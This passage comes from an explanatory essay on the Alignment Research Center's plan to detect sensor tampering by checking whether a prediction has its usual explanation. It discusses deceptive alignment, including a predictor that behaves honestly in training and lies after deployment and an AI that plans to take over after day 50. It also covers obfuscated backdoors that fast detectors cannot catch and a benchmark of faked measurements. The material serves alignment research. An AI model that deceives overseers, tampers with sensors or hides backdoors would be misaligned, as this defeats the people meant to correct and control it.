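The last row of the table has the same total tampering as the second, 0.002, but the test gives the opposite result. Suppose the four kinds of tampering are freezing the picture, replacing the feed, overwriting the camera's memory and putting a screen in front of the lens. Each has a probability of 0.0005, so the allowance of 0.0009 can cover any one of them but not two. A plan equally likely to lead to any of the four therefore scores 0.75.

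The result depends on how the explanation divides the predictor into mechanisms. If the predictor handles all four kinds with one shared step ("the camera sends a picture of something other than the room"), an explanation may treat that step as a single mechanism with probability 0.002, and the test would then pass all four.

Dividing everything more finely doesn't solve the problem, because it splits honest mechanisms too. If π splits "a guard stops a thief" into ten methods with a probability of 0.0005 each, the test flags every one. An owner would like π to divide tampering finely and defences coarsely, but he can't ask for that without knowing which mechanisms are tampering.

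Contamination may also concentrate in one mechanism. A planner that searches for good images will probably settle on whichever trick works best and reuse it, whereas human thieves might use a variety of tricks. Cases from such a planner are therefore most likely to push a single kind of tampering above the allowance.

#### A list with no tolerance

Xu's simpler version of the test, which flags any mechanism missing from a list built from the trusted cases, is more fragile. It has no ε, so one unnoticed case of tampering in a million puts that kind of tampering on the list. Inspectors can also add to the list after a false alarm, so if an inspector mistakes tampering for a false alarm once, the test will no longer flag that kind of tampering.

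### Contaminated data at a water-treatment plant

Ordinary anomaly detection provides some evidence about how much damage a few bad records can do. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on sensor and actuator records from a water-treatment testbed called SWaT. The dataset covers both normal operation and attacks, but each detector learns only from the normal records, then gives an alarm when a new reading looks too different from them.

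The researchers contaminated the normal records with attack records, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal pool. They scored the detectors on clean test data with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. The table shows the largest drop in F1 for each of five of the eleven detectors under any form of contamination.

| Detector | How it judges a new reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss |
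|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded its surroundings are, compared with those of its 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| LSTM autoencoder | How well a neural network reconstructs a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Principal component analysis | How well the main directions of variation reconstruct it | 0.813 | 0.045 |
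| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits of the data separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Much of the damage came at low levels of contamination. When Ozbek and colleagues added randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the pool, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 fell from 0.848 to about 0.335. That detector uses only the fifth-nearest record, so five similar attacks among the "normal" records can make the next one appear normal. Principal component analysis summarises the whole dataset by the directions that account for 90% of its variance, and a small number of attack records barely change those directions.

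Two other forms of contamination did less harm in small amounts. Adding the attack records closest to the average normal reading caused serious failures in some detectors only as more were added. Adding mild random noise to some of the normal records had little effect, but the researchers tried only one level of noise and don't claim that the detectors resist other kinds of corruption.

Isolation forest performed no worse with contaminated training data, but it missed about 42% of attacks even when the data was clean. The local outlier factor missed about 14% of attacks with clean data, but more than 70% in at least one contaminated setting.

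These figures come from one dataset, and for most of the detectors the researchers split it at random, so nearly identical readings from the same attack could be in both the contaminated training pool and the test. That probably makes neighbour-based methods look more fragile than they would against an unfamiliar attack. But the researchers also helped the detectors by setting each alarm threshold on separate, uncontaminated data with correctly labelled attacks. The vault's owner has no such data for the tampering that worries him most.

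The study bears on ARC's test only by analogy. All eleven detectors use statistics to look for unusual readings, without explaining why a model produced an output, whereas in the vault the tampered picture may be identical to an honest one. The nearest-neighbour detector fails much as Xu's list would, because a few bad examples are enough to make a kind of attack look normal. Principal component analysis is closer to the version with a tolerance, since both ignore whatever accounts for only a small part of the data. The study's percentages don't carry over to a test of explanations, which nobody has built.

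### A model that considers deception in every case

The trusted cases can be contaminated even if the diamond is where the cameras show it in every one of them, because the predictor may be giving accurate predictions only as part of a plan to deceive people later. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment.

The Alignment Research Center's post gives the example of a network trained to predict videos that chooses whichever outputs it expects to result in the most paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it has to in order to survive. After deployment, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network produce both kinds of answer, so a test that only checked which parts were active would not distinguish them.

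In a comment under the Alignment Research Center's post, Vikrant Varma objected that π would then already include the deceptive reasoning. The network's thoughts about deception, perhaps prompted by reading ARC's post on anomaly detection, would help cause its outputs even when it behaves well. A complete explanation of its good behaviour would therefore have to include those thoughts, and the same explanation might also cover its later betrayal.

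Christiano replied that the decision can be in π without being in every sub-explanation. The model always decides to tell the truth on the trusted cases, so a sub-explanation can treat the decision as a constant and still account for those cases. If the model later decides to lie and answers that the diamond will stay in the vault, that sub-explanation still has the decision fixed at "tell the truth". It implies that the model would answer that the diamond will be gone, so it doesn't explain the lie, and the test flags the lie.

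Xu applies the same idea to an example from Filan. An AI system plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. It checks the date every day, and its training covers only the first 40 days. Filan wasn't sure that the takeover would count as a new mechanism, because the system follows the same plan throughout. Xu answers that any explanation of the system's good behaviour must include the claim that the check always returns "before day 50". That claim is false on day 50, so the test flags the system without anyone knowing what it was about to do.

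Xu acknowledges that this answer has a drawback, because many harmless facts are also constant in training. If every trusted case dates from before 2024, a model that detects the date will trigger the same alarm on January 1, 2024. Fixing constants can catch a dormant plan only if developers can tolerate alarms about other changes.

#### One motive throughout

Matolcsi doubts that there is a good way to define the usual reasons. A narrow definition causes constant false alarms in new situations. Under a broad one, a scheming model that betrays its overseers is still acting for its usual reason, because it also behaved well in training to gain power in the long run. He never understood why ARC believed that a suitable definition must exist.

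*Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* raises a similar objection. If an aligned model and a misaligned one behave identically on the trusted cases, the misaligned one can act for bad reasons there and for the same reasons later. Developers want the test to accept familiar reasons in unfamiliar situations, since otherwise it would reject honest behavior that is merely new. But such a test might also accept an attempted takeover, because the misaligned model's reasons would be familiar too.

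After rereading ARC's post, Daniels-Koch thought he was "mostly right" but had framed the problem in a somewhat confused way. He decided it made more sense to see the method as flagging all abnormal reasons by default, including deceptive alignment. Developers would then try to reduce the false alarms, for instance by comparing the common causes of the sensors' readings. The basic test may well catch the betrayal, so the difficulty lies in reducing false alarms, because a change meant to stop the test from flagging new defences might also stop it from flagging the betrayal.

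Matolcsi and Christiano disagree partly because they use the word "reason" differently. Matolcsi's "usual reason" is a goal, which doesn't change. Christiano's reply concerns the steps between the goal and the output, and one of those steps changes when the model decides to lie. ARC intends π to describe such steps. In the same comments, Christiano writes that a heuristic argument can't just assert that the predictor works, and has to go through which activations vary together and why. An explanation consisting only of "the model does whatever gains it power" would leave out the decision whether to lie. If π does describe these steps, Christiano's reply is a good answer to the case of a model whose decisions in training were always honest.

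Matolcsi notes that a scheming model might carry out small, invisible acts of subversion during training, so that its final betrayal isn't wholly new. How much this weakens the test depends on the tolerance, which is the share of good-looking answers on the trusted cases that a sub-explanation is allowed to lose. Suppose a model gives 10,000 such answers and is subtly misleading in five of them. Replacing its decision about whether to be truthful with a fixed "tell the truth" loses up to 0.05% of those answers. That is within a tolerance of 0.1%, so the test can still flag a later lie. If the model is misleading in 200 answers, the same replacement could lose 2%. Every plausibly good sub-explanation may then have to keep the decision as the model computes it, and the test would miss the later lie.

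A sub-explanation could still separate small lies from large ones if the model decides on them by different steps, because the sub-explanation could then keep the steps for small lies and drop those for large ones. But a single rule, such as "lie when nobody can check", would cover both, and a model that followed it would contaminate any reference distribution that contained enough cases nobody could check.

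Daniels-Koch mentions that a test could avoid the question of motive by tracking the reasons for the predicted measurements and ignoring the reasons for the AI system's actions. Xu's proposal does this by leaving the planner out of the computation, so a scheming planner's motives don't affect the test.

That depends on the predictor making honest predictions. When Filan raises the possibility that a supposed predictor might be trying to fool its developers, Xu says that a benign predictor is the simplest setting to think about but an unrealistic assumption in many cases. If a single network both plans and predicts, or if the predictor is the schemer, as in the paperclip example, the developers must again rely on Christiano's reply.

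### What each remedy costs

Xu asks himself in the interview, "How do you know that your clean set is clean?" He calls the question complicated and suggests starting with an AI system whose weights are still random. Such a system can't do anything coherent, let alone hack all the sensors, so if the diamond appears on camera, the system hasn't faked it. Developers could then check whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a more capable system.

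Using early data, from when a random system runs the vault, rules out tampering by the AI system, but a human thief can still tamper with the cameras. A random system also can't defend anything, so the reference distribution would consist mostly of quiet days and the test would treat nearly every clever defence as abnormal. Later systems would provide more varied cases, but they are also more able to deceive the people who select those cases. Matolcsi suspects that no dataset can be both diverse enough to be useful and clean enough to contain no misaligned behaviour.

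Developers can require more evidence before they count a diamond as "appearing safe". Suppose tampering has a probability of 0.002, and the owner now counts a case only if the object on the pedestal also has the right weight. If 95% of tampered cases fail this check, the probability of tampering falls to 0.0001. If a faulty scale also rules out 10% of the honest cases, *P* falls to about 0.81 and the allowance at ε = 0.001 falls to about 0.0008. The test then flags tampering again and still passes the guards, whose probability is now 0.0045.

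Weighing the diamond before trusting a case is worthwhile, even though this stricter standard excludes a tenth of the honest cases. But the check works well only if the thieves didn't know about it. A thief who expects the owner to weigh the diamond will leave a fake of the right weight, so the cases that pass will include the best fakes.

For many tasks, developers may not be able to set a strict standard at all. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about test problems in which a model can falsify several measurements at once, claims that developers can construct robust and redundant measurements. A commenter there doubts they can do this for most of the important things people want AI systems to do. Developers can measure a diamond's weight and refractive index, but it is much less clear what they would measure to check whether strategic advice is good. Daniels-Koch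 also questions whether human or AI feedback counts as a robust measurement.

Adding sensors makes it much less likely that all of them are wrong by accident. If the camera and the pressure plate each give a false good reading in 0.2% of cases, and the two failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.0004% of cases. But a thief who wants to hide a theft will tamper with both, so a second sensor may not help against planned deception.

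The two-sensor repair for novel defences has the same weakness, because it works only if a sub-explanation can omit the link from tampering to the agreement between the sensors. If thieves tampered with both sensors in 0.2% of the trusted cases, omitting the link loses about 0.002 of the 0.9. This is more than the allowed 0.0009, so the sub-explanation has to keep the link, and the repaired test also passes cases where both sensors were tampered with.

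New sensors also need new trusted cases. Xu explains to Filan that if developers add a sixth camera, the test will ignore it until they provide trusted cases in which all six cameras are accurate. He suggests adding cameras gradually and using the first five to check the cases for the sixth. This saves the developers from starting again, but cases in which a trick fools the first five cameras can enter the new set. The sixth camera helps catch these cases only if it contradicts the other five and people investigate.

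Raising the tolerance ε is the easiest remedy because it requires no new data, but it increases false alarms. In the example, an ε of 0.012 flags the guards. Raising ε also worsens the problem of many small causes. If a predictor uses equally common heuristics, the test flags every image once there are 1,000 of them at ε = 0.001, 334 at 0.003, or 84 at 0.012.

The owner can offset some of this by staging burglaries, which makes known defences more common in the trusted cases. With tampering at 0.01 and ε at 0.012, the test passes guards if they stop thieves in more than 1.08% of cases, so raising that figure to 3% would leave a comfortable gap without cleaning the rest of the data. But a defence the AI system has yet to invent will be rarer than the tampering the owner failed to notice, and any tolerance large enough to flag the tampering will flag that defence too.

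## Could tampering pass the test even when the trusted cases are clean?

Suppose the owner's trusted cases are clean, meaning the diamond was there every time the camera showed it and the predictor gave tampering almost no weight. The test could still pass a frozen camera if the explanation of the good images also covered the theft, so that no part of it failed when the diamond was stolen. It could also pass one if part of the explanation failed but nobody could detect the failure in a reasonable time.

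### An explanation that also fits the theft

In a comment under the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar argues that the explanation the test uses may not be the one the owner cares about. The owner's explanation, ɸ, is that there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the predictor models the world roughly as people do. The test's explanation, π, may contain nothing that people would recognise as a diamond. Both account for the trusted cases, but Kumar worries about a new case that π still accounts for and ɸ doesn't.

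For example, π may include a step that looks like object permanence, the principle that things stay put unless something moves them. The step might be a group of circuits that only happened to behave that way on the trusted cases. In a new case, those circuits could run as usual even though the diamond is gone. Or the predictor might have a concept close to "diamond" that people would reject if they understood it. Vikrant Varma adds that a very capable robber could exploit a notion of permanence that people don't share.

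Christiano replies that one sub-explanation that fits the trusted cases but not the new one is enough to flag the new case. Kumar had asked whether ARC was assuming that the predictor contains a recognisable model of the world. Christiano doesn't assume this, and is happy to suppose that the predictor's concepts are as strange as possible, provided they lead to the appearance of stable diamonds.

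So Kumar needs a case in which *every* plausibly good sub-explanation covers the theft. Christiano couldn't construct one and tentatively believed that nobody could. He asked what event could make the diamond look undisturbed, and what circuit would naturally handle both that event and an ordinary quiet day. He would accept an answer set in fictional physics.

The swapped diamond is a natural candidate for tampering that passes the test. Suppose the predictor follows the rule "if nothing leaves the pedestal while the camera is recording, show the same object in the next frame". The rule applies because the robber makes the swap between frames. But a predictor with only this rule would show a perfect diamond even if the robber left a lump of coal. That prediction would be wrong, and Christiano isn't very worried about wrong predictions, because developers can correct them by training on the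 new data.

To predict both good and bad fakes correctly, the predictor has to compute what the robber puts on the pedestal. In the trusted cases this is always "nothing", so a sub-explanation can fix it at that value. Removing the diamond then leads to an image of an empty pedestal, so the test flags the swap.

I think this favours Christiano wherever the predictor has a separate step to fix.

 It is no help against a predictor that gets both cases right with a single computation that never separates them.

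### Can anyone prove the approach wrong?

In another comment, which he marked as bold and not very confident, Kumar claims that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would have to be a case in which:

1. the predictor correctly predicts an image of a safe diamond
2. the predictor "knows" that the diamond isn't safe
3. the usual explanation of such images still applies

Kumar thinks the last two conditions contradict each other, because a predictor that knows the diamond is gone isn't producing the image in the usual way. He suspects that ARC has in effect defined knowledge in terms of explanations and then declared the problem solved because one can search over explanations.

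Christiano answers that much of the plan could fail in ordinary ways. ARC might not find a usable notion of explanation, a way to check an explanation against a single input, or a fast enough search. He grants that the plan also depends on a fuzzier philosophical claim: if every small heuristic argument that explains the trusted cases also applies to a new input, the model doesn't know that anything weird is happening there. He says this claim isn't true by definition and describes three ways to look for evidence against it.

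People could look for a model that seems to know, in the everyday sense, the difference between two mechanisms that no heuristic argument separates. They could also leave aside what the model knows and look for a plausible way that training might produce a model pursuing a complex tampering plan that no heuristic argument can distinguish from normal behaviour. If ARC solves its technical problems, researchers can also run the method on known cases of tampering and count how many it misses. Success wouldn't prove that the method catches tampering in the real world. Christiano still thinks it would be stronger evidence than most alignment methods can offer, because he sees no reason for the method to stop working when models reach roughly human ability.

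Kumar's objection holds if knowledge means what he suspects. But the 2021 report gave a criterion that doesn't mention explanations. By that standard, a model knows a fact if a feature of its computation tracks the fact and the model predicts better because of it, so all three of Kumar's conditions could hold at once. The claim would be refuted if researchers found a unit that switches on exactly when the diamond leaves, showed that disabling it makes the predictions worse, and still found that every plausibly good sub-explanation covers the image.

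The claim is falsifiable in principle but hard to test at present, because nobody can carry out the last step without a formal notion of explanation. Christiano partly concedes this, comparing the situation to a three-step plan whose third step is hard to evaluate before anyone knows how the first went.

### What a flag implies about the model's knowledge

If Christiano's claim is true and the search is thorough, the test flags every case in which the model knows that something weird is happening. A flag shows only that the prediction depends on something the explanation of the trusted cases doesn't need, so it doesn't imply that the model knows about a theft. In the earlier worked example, the test flagged a case in which a burst pipe drove a thief away, even though the predictor had correctly computed that the diamond was safe.

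When the test passes a tampered case, Christiano's claim implies that the predictor doesn't know about the tampering. The owner has still lost the diamond. Because "knowledge" is still so vague, Christiano is wary of excusing a method for eliciting knowledge on the grounds that the model never knew about the tampering. An AI system might competently disempower people without knowing, in any clear sense, that it was doing so.

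### How 561 passes a test for primes

Christiano's best example of how this could happen is the Fermat test, the quick check for primes described earlier, which he discusses in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). A number *n* passes for a smaller number *a*, called the base, if dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Repeated squaring makes the calculation fast even when *n* has hundreds of digits.

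Most numbers that aren't prime soon fail Fermat's primality test. With base 2, for instance, 15 fails because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 when divided by 15. But the Carmichael number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every base.

To see why, take each prime factor *p* separately. If *p* divides *a*, it also divides *a*⁵⁶¹, so both leave remainder 0 when divided by *p*. If it doesn't, *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem. For the three factors, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves remainder 1, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. Therefore *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17 and, since these are different primes, of their product, 561.

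The last step works because 561 is square-free, meaning that no prime divides it twice. ARC's post omits this condition and requires only that *p* − 1 divide *n* − 1 for every prime factor *p* of *n*. The number 9 meets that requirement, since 2 divides 8, but it fails the test because dividing 2⁹ = 512 by 9 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2.

A prime such as 563 passes for a much simpler reason. Its only prime factor is itself, so 562 only has to divide 562, whereas 561 passes only because three separate divisibility conditions all hold.

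The Rabin–Miller test can tell the two numbers apart. If *n* is prime and *x*² leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, then *x* must leave either 1 or *n* − 1, because *x*² − 1 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The test starts from *a*^(*n* − 1) and keeps halving the exponent while the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even. If *n* is prime, the first remainder other than 1 must be *n* − 1.

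| Power of 2 | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only smaller positive numbers whose squares leave 1, so 561 can't be prime. For 563, 2⁵⁶² leaves 1 and 2²⁸¹ leaves 562, as the test requires of a prime. A few bases don't show that 561 is composite. Base 50 is one, because 50³⁵ leaves 560 and all the later squares leave 1. Only 10 of the 560 possible bases fail, so trying several at random almost always shows that 561 is composite.

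### A camera that works like the Fermat test

Suppose people had the Fermat test but no stronger one. They could still tell 561 from a prime by factoring it, but nobody knows a fast way to factor general numbers with many hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer. Christiano's analogy applies to the vault as follows.

| Numbers | Vault |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predictor shows a safe diamond |
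| The number is prime | The diamond is there |
| The number is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the sensors |
| Someone searches for a passing number with an extra property | The planner searches for a good-looking plan that is also feasible |
| A stronger test separates primes from Carmichael numbers | A procedure separates honest predictions from tampering |

There are only 7 Carmichael numbers below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, but a search can make them common among its results. Suppose someone wants a number above 100 that passes the Fermat test for every base and whose digits add up to 12. Any number with that digit sum is a multiple of 3, so no prime above 100 qualifies, and the first number the search finds is 561, a Carmichael number. Similarly, if a thief is too skilled for any honest defence a planner can carry out, the only plans left that look good are ones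 that tamper with the sensors.

This failure differs from Kumar's. The sub-explanation "it passed because it is prime" covers more than 99% of the passing numbers below 10,000 and doesn't cover 561, so it is exactly the kind the test needs. But in this imagined world, there is no fast way to check whether it applies to a particular large number.

In this situation, which Christiano calls "extremely weird", the predictor would do the same computation whether or not the diamond was there, and it couldn't report the difference even if it were trying to be honest. The planner could still use the predictor's output to find tampering plans that work.

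### Is there always a fast way to tell?

The main hope of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022 was that any two sufficiently different mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. In comments on ARC's post, Christiano lists cases that fit this principle. One is the determinant of a large matrix with mostly zero entries, which may be zero because the positions of those entries make every term zero, or because non-zero terms happen to cancel.

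For example, a two-by-two matrix can have determinant zero because of where its zeros are or because its entries happen to cancel. With rows (2, 3) and (0, 0), the determinant is zero whatever the top row contains. With rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), it is zero because 12 − 12 = 0. Replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers distinguishes the two cases, because the first determinant stays zero and the second almost certainly does not.

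Even so, Christiano estimated only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the principle is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He thought that was high enough to make the question a priority.

One reason to doubt the principle is its breadth. It covers all circuits, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and Christiano had seen nothing like it. The result of the Fermat test depends on a number's factors but doesn't reveal them, and a determinant can show that a matching exists without identifying it. These examples make it seem less odd that a hidden structure could affect a circuit's output without being detectable. Christiano didn't consider the lack of a known counterexample strong evidence for the principle, partly because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for one.

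Christiano's other reason is that a stronger test may exist but be hard to find. People had the Fermat test for primes long before they had a fast, reliable one, which he dates to the 1970s. Mathematicians would have learned something fundamental from a method that automatically improved the Fermat test without using any facts about numbers. Similarly, training might find a predictor without finding the procedure that separates its mechanisms.

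Christiano wanted to describe the stronger test as a small change to the weaker one, such as an instruction to randomise certain parts of it. If the instruction needed fewer parameters than the weaker test, finding it might be no harder than finding the weaker test. He saw no obvious way to do this but thought it plausible, especially for a test that replaces the base *a* with a simple polynomial, *a* + *X*. If the approach worked for primes, he would be meaningfully more optimistic about the whole principle.

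### Backdoors that no fast detector can catch

Two years later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved that some unusual outputs are undetectable in practice. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger. The paper studies it as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function that answers each input with 0 or 1.
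2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the ordinary one on almost all inputs.
4. A defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and, as in ARC's test, has to judge one input rather than the whole model. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could pick any two similar functions and call either one the original, so the defender could only guess.

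A defender with unlimited time wins with high confidence if the attacker alters few enough answers. The limit depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. To win, the defender can train new functions on samples from the suspect function and take a vote of their outputs on the input. Those samples will usually miss the altered answers, so the vote gives the answer the unaltered function would have given.

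Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with limited time can lose when the model is a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates), under two cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. He then "punctures" the key, so it works everywhere except on the trigger, and writes the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the circuit. Finally, he obfuscates the circuit, which scrambles its description but preserves its behaviour.

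The proof compares both functions with a third, which has a punctured key but the right answer written in. This third function behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscation prevents any fast defender from telling them apart. It differs from the altered function in only one answer, and the punctured key gives no usable clue about what that answer should be. The defender therefore does almost no better than chance, even though he has the trigger.

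This doesn't refute the 2022 principle, because each altered circuit still has a fast discriminator, namely a short program that checks whether the input is the trigger. But the theorem shows that a defender can't work out this program from the circuit alone, so its existence doesn't help the owner of a vault. Christiano had already accepted a similar case in 2022. If someone obfuscates the circuit "A or B", a program with the secret key can undo the obfuscation and check which of the two is true. He didn't count this case as a violation because the program exists, even though it is hard to find.

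The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. But trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand, so obfuscation in a looser sense is a realistic concern. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. In the construction, a defender with the original key could calculate the right answer for the trigger and see that the circuit's answer was wrong. Records of training might let developers detect wrong answers from a real network in a similar way, though nobody has shown that they would.

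The paper's most encouraging result for ARC's approach concerns decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A detector can catch a backdoor by counting the questions a tree uses on an input. Suppose the trees have at most 100 possible endpoints, the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, and the altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in a trillion. Because the trees disagree so rarely, at least one of them must use 20 or more questions on the trigger. The chance that the original tree uses that many on a random input is at most 100/2²⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, so a long path is good evidence of a backdoor.

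Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its answer. They also describe an obstacle to extending it, found by Thomas Read. His example has a logical formula and an altered version that disagree on exactly one input. Looking for a gate that receives an unusual pattern doesn't catch that input, because Read writes the altered formula so that each gate receives every possible pattern at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the mechanism behind the disagreement, so a working test may have to reorganise a computation before it looks for anomalies.

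### Do surprising facts about circuits have explanations?

The test from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also assumes that an explanation π exists. ARC's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns that assumption into a mathematical conjecture. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

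The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate's output determines its input. Each circuit takes and returns 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. When *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none would be about *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴.

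Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that there is always some reason, and that a fast program could verify it with the help of a short hint. The program must accept at least one hint for every circuit with the property, but for 99% of random circuits it must reject every hint.

Neyman reports in a comment that when ARC experimented with small circuits, those generated in one suggested way had very obvious structure behind the property. This is weak support, since small circuits have little room for hidden structure. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, adds that the principle doesn't require a reason for every coincidence. For example, if 10 bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and each should occur 1% of the time, about ten will occur without needing an explanation.

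Proving the conjecture would not settle the 2022 principle. Mathematicians can fully explain why 561 passes the Fermat test and why 563 does, but those explanations don't by themselves give a fast way to tell which one applies to a 300-digit number. If the conjecture is false, the test has an earlier problem, because some of a predictor's regularities may have no π at all. ARC writes that it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

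In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. Even if these explanations always exist and finding them is tractable, it wouldn't follow that tampering is always distinguishable.

### What remains if tampering is indistinguishable

If no fast procedure can separate tampering from honest predictions, other approaches to alignment face the same problem. Developers couldn't train the direct translator from the 2021 report, however well they rewarded honest answers, because there would be no such procedure for training to find. Interpretability couldn't find one either. Christiano therefore suggests three fallbacks, each of which relies on a further fact about tampering.

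The most direct approach is to make sensors so hard to corrupt that doing the job honestly is easier. Developers could install many redundant sensors, attack them to find weaknesses, and use other AI systems to help. They could then reject any record of actions and observations that might involve tampering, which wouldn't require a sensor that always detects a rebellion.

The Alignment Research Center is uneasy about relying on this. If a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a dataset, AI systems that successfully rebelled could rewrite the dataset afterwards. The approach could also lead to a world where the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power stops them.

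A less demanding goal is to ensure that a planner can't tamper with the sensors without trying to. Suppose a random plan protects the diamond one time in a million and fools the sensors one time in a trillion. A planner that tries random plans until one looks good will then choose tampering only about once in a million searches. A more skilful planner raises both probabilities, but if it raises them by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change. The danger is a planner that specifically favours tampering. Christiano hopes that such a planner must contain something that distinguishes tampering from honest work, even if the predictor doesn't, and that developers could detect it.

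He regards this last step as the main obstacle. If a predictor can foresee success without separating the mechanisms, a planner may be able to propose successful plans without separating them either. But he notes that the primality example can't easily be adapted to show this, so the two problems may be different. A planner could also build another agent and leave the tampering to it. That agent would still have to tamper deliberately, which developers might be able to detect.

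The last fallback is to verify that the AI system understands what it is doing. Developers would define knowledge formally, design a method that catches any tampering the system knows about, and then check that the system's understanding is good enough for the method to apply. Christiano suspects that cases like the Fermat test arise only because being prime is more like a raw fact, with little interesting internal structure. A theft has many parts, including a thief, an open door and an empty pedestal, and a predictor that models how they interact may be unable to treat the theft and a quiet day alike. Developers could also monitor how hard it is for the system to answer questions honestly about what is happening, and treat growing difficulty as a warning.

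## What have experiments shown so far?

Nobody appears to have run ARC's test on a large trained network, because nobody appears to have computed the explanation π that the test needs. The 2026 guarantees from Wu and colleagues cover wide networks with random weights, which haven't learned to predict anything. ARC says its current goal is "outperforming random sampling when it comes to understanding neural network outputs", which is a much earlier step.

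Random sampling means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. It gives a figure without explaining it, like the "just because" reason in the 2021 report. It works well for common behaviour, since 10,000 runs will usually estimate a rate of 50% to within a percentage point. But 10,000 runs will probably miss something that happens once in a million runs. A method that uses the weights to get a better estimate in the same computing time must have found some structure in the network. Developers would still have to divide the resulting explanation into parts and apply them to single predictions.

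The experiments so far use a model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute for a given input, as a stand-in for its reasons. If a model shows a diamond for an unusual reason, its activations will probably look unusual too. Unusual activations are a less certain sign of an unusual reason, because activations can differ in ways that don't affect the output.

### A benchmark for measurement tampering

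Redwood Research built the first test problems of this kind. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four text datasets where each case has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. The measurements are always right on the trusted cases but sometimes wrong on a wider, untrusted set, and the developers don't know which of those cases have wrong measurements. When every measurement looks good, the case is a "real positive" if the outcome is good and a "fake positive" if it is bad.

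A detector has to separate real positives from fake ones without training on any labelled fakes. It starts from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements, much as the vault's predictor predicts the camera image. Detectors are scored by AUROC, the probability that a random real positive is ranked above a random fake one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Trusted cases |
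|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code in which a protector and a robber act on a list that holds a diamond | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether "Diamond" appears when the code prints it | Code built only from 29 simple templates |
| Generated stories | An AI system's plan for reaching a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank, and in the transaction records | Simply written stories with fewer variations |
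| Text properties | A text and a list of edits, each with a condition | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Texts with a restricted set of conditions |
| Function correctness | A program, its task and its test cases | Whether each test passes | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the protector's code makes the vault always report a diamond's shine and print as if it held a diamond. It also adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then removes the real diamond, and all three measurements still look good. The dataset's training data has 5,000 trusted cases and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives, and 15% have measurements that contradict one another.

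Roger and colleagues compared two simple baselines with several other methods. One baseline trains a model on the trusted cases alone and relies on what it learns carrying over to the other cases. The other trains the model to predict the measurements in all cases, in case it is less confident when the measurements are faked. Four of the other methods use the data more cleverly, and three of those train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

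| Method | What it does | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Trains a probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases with contradictory measurements | Failed tampering may resemble successful tampering |
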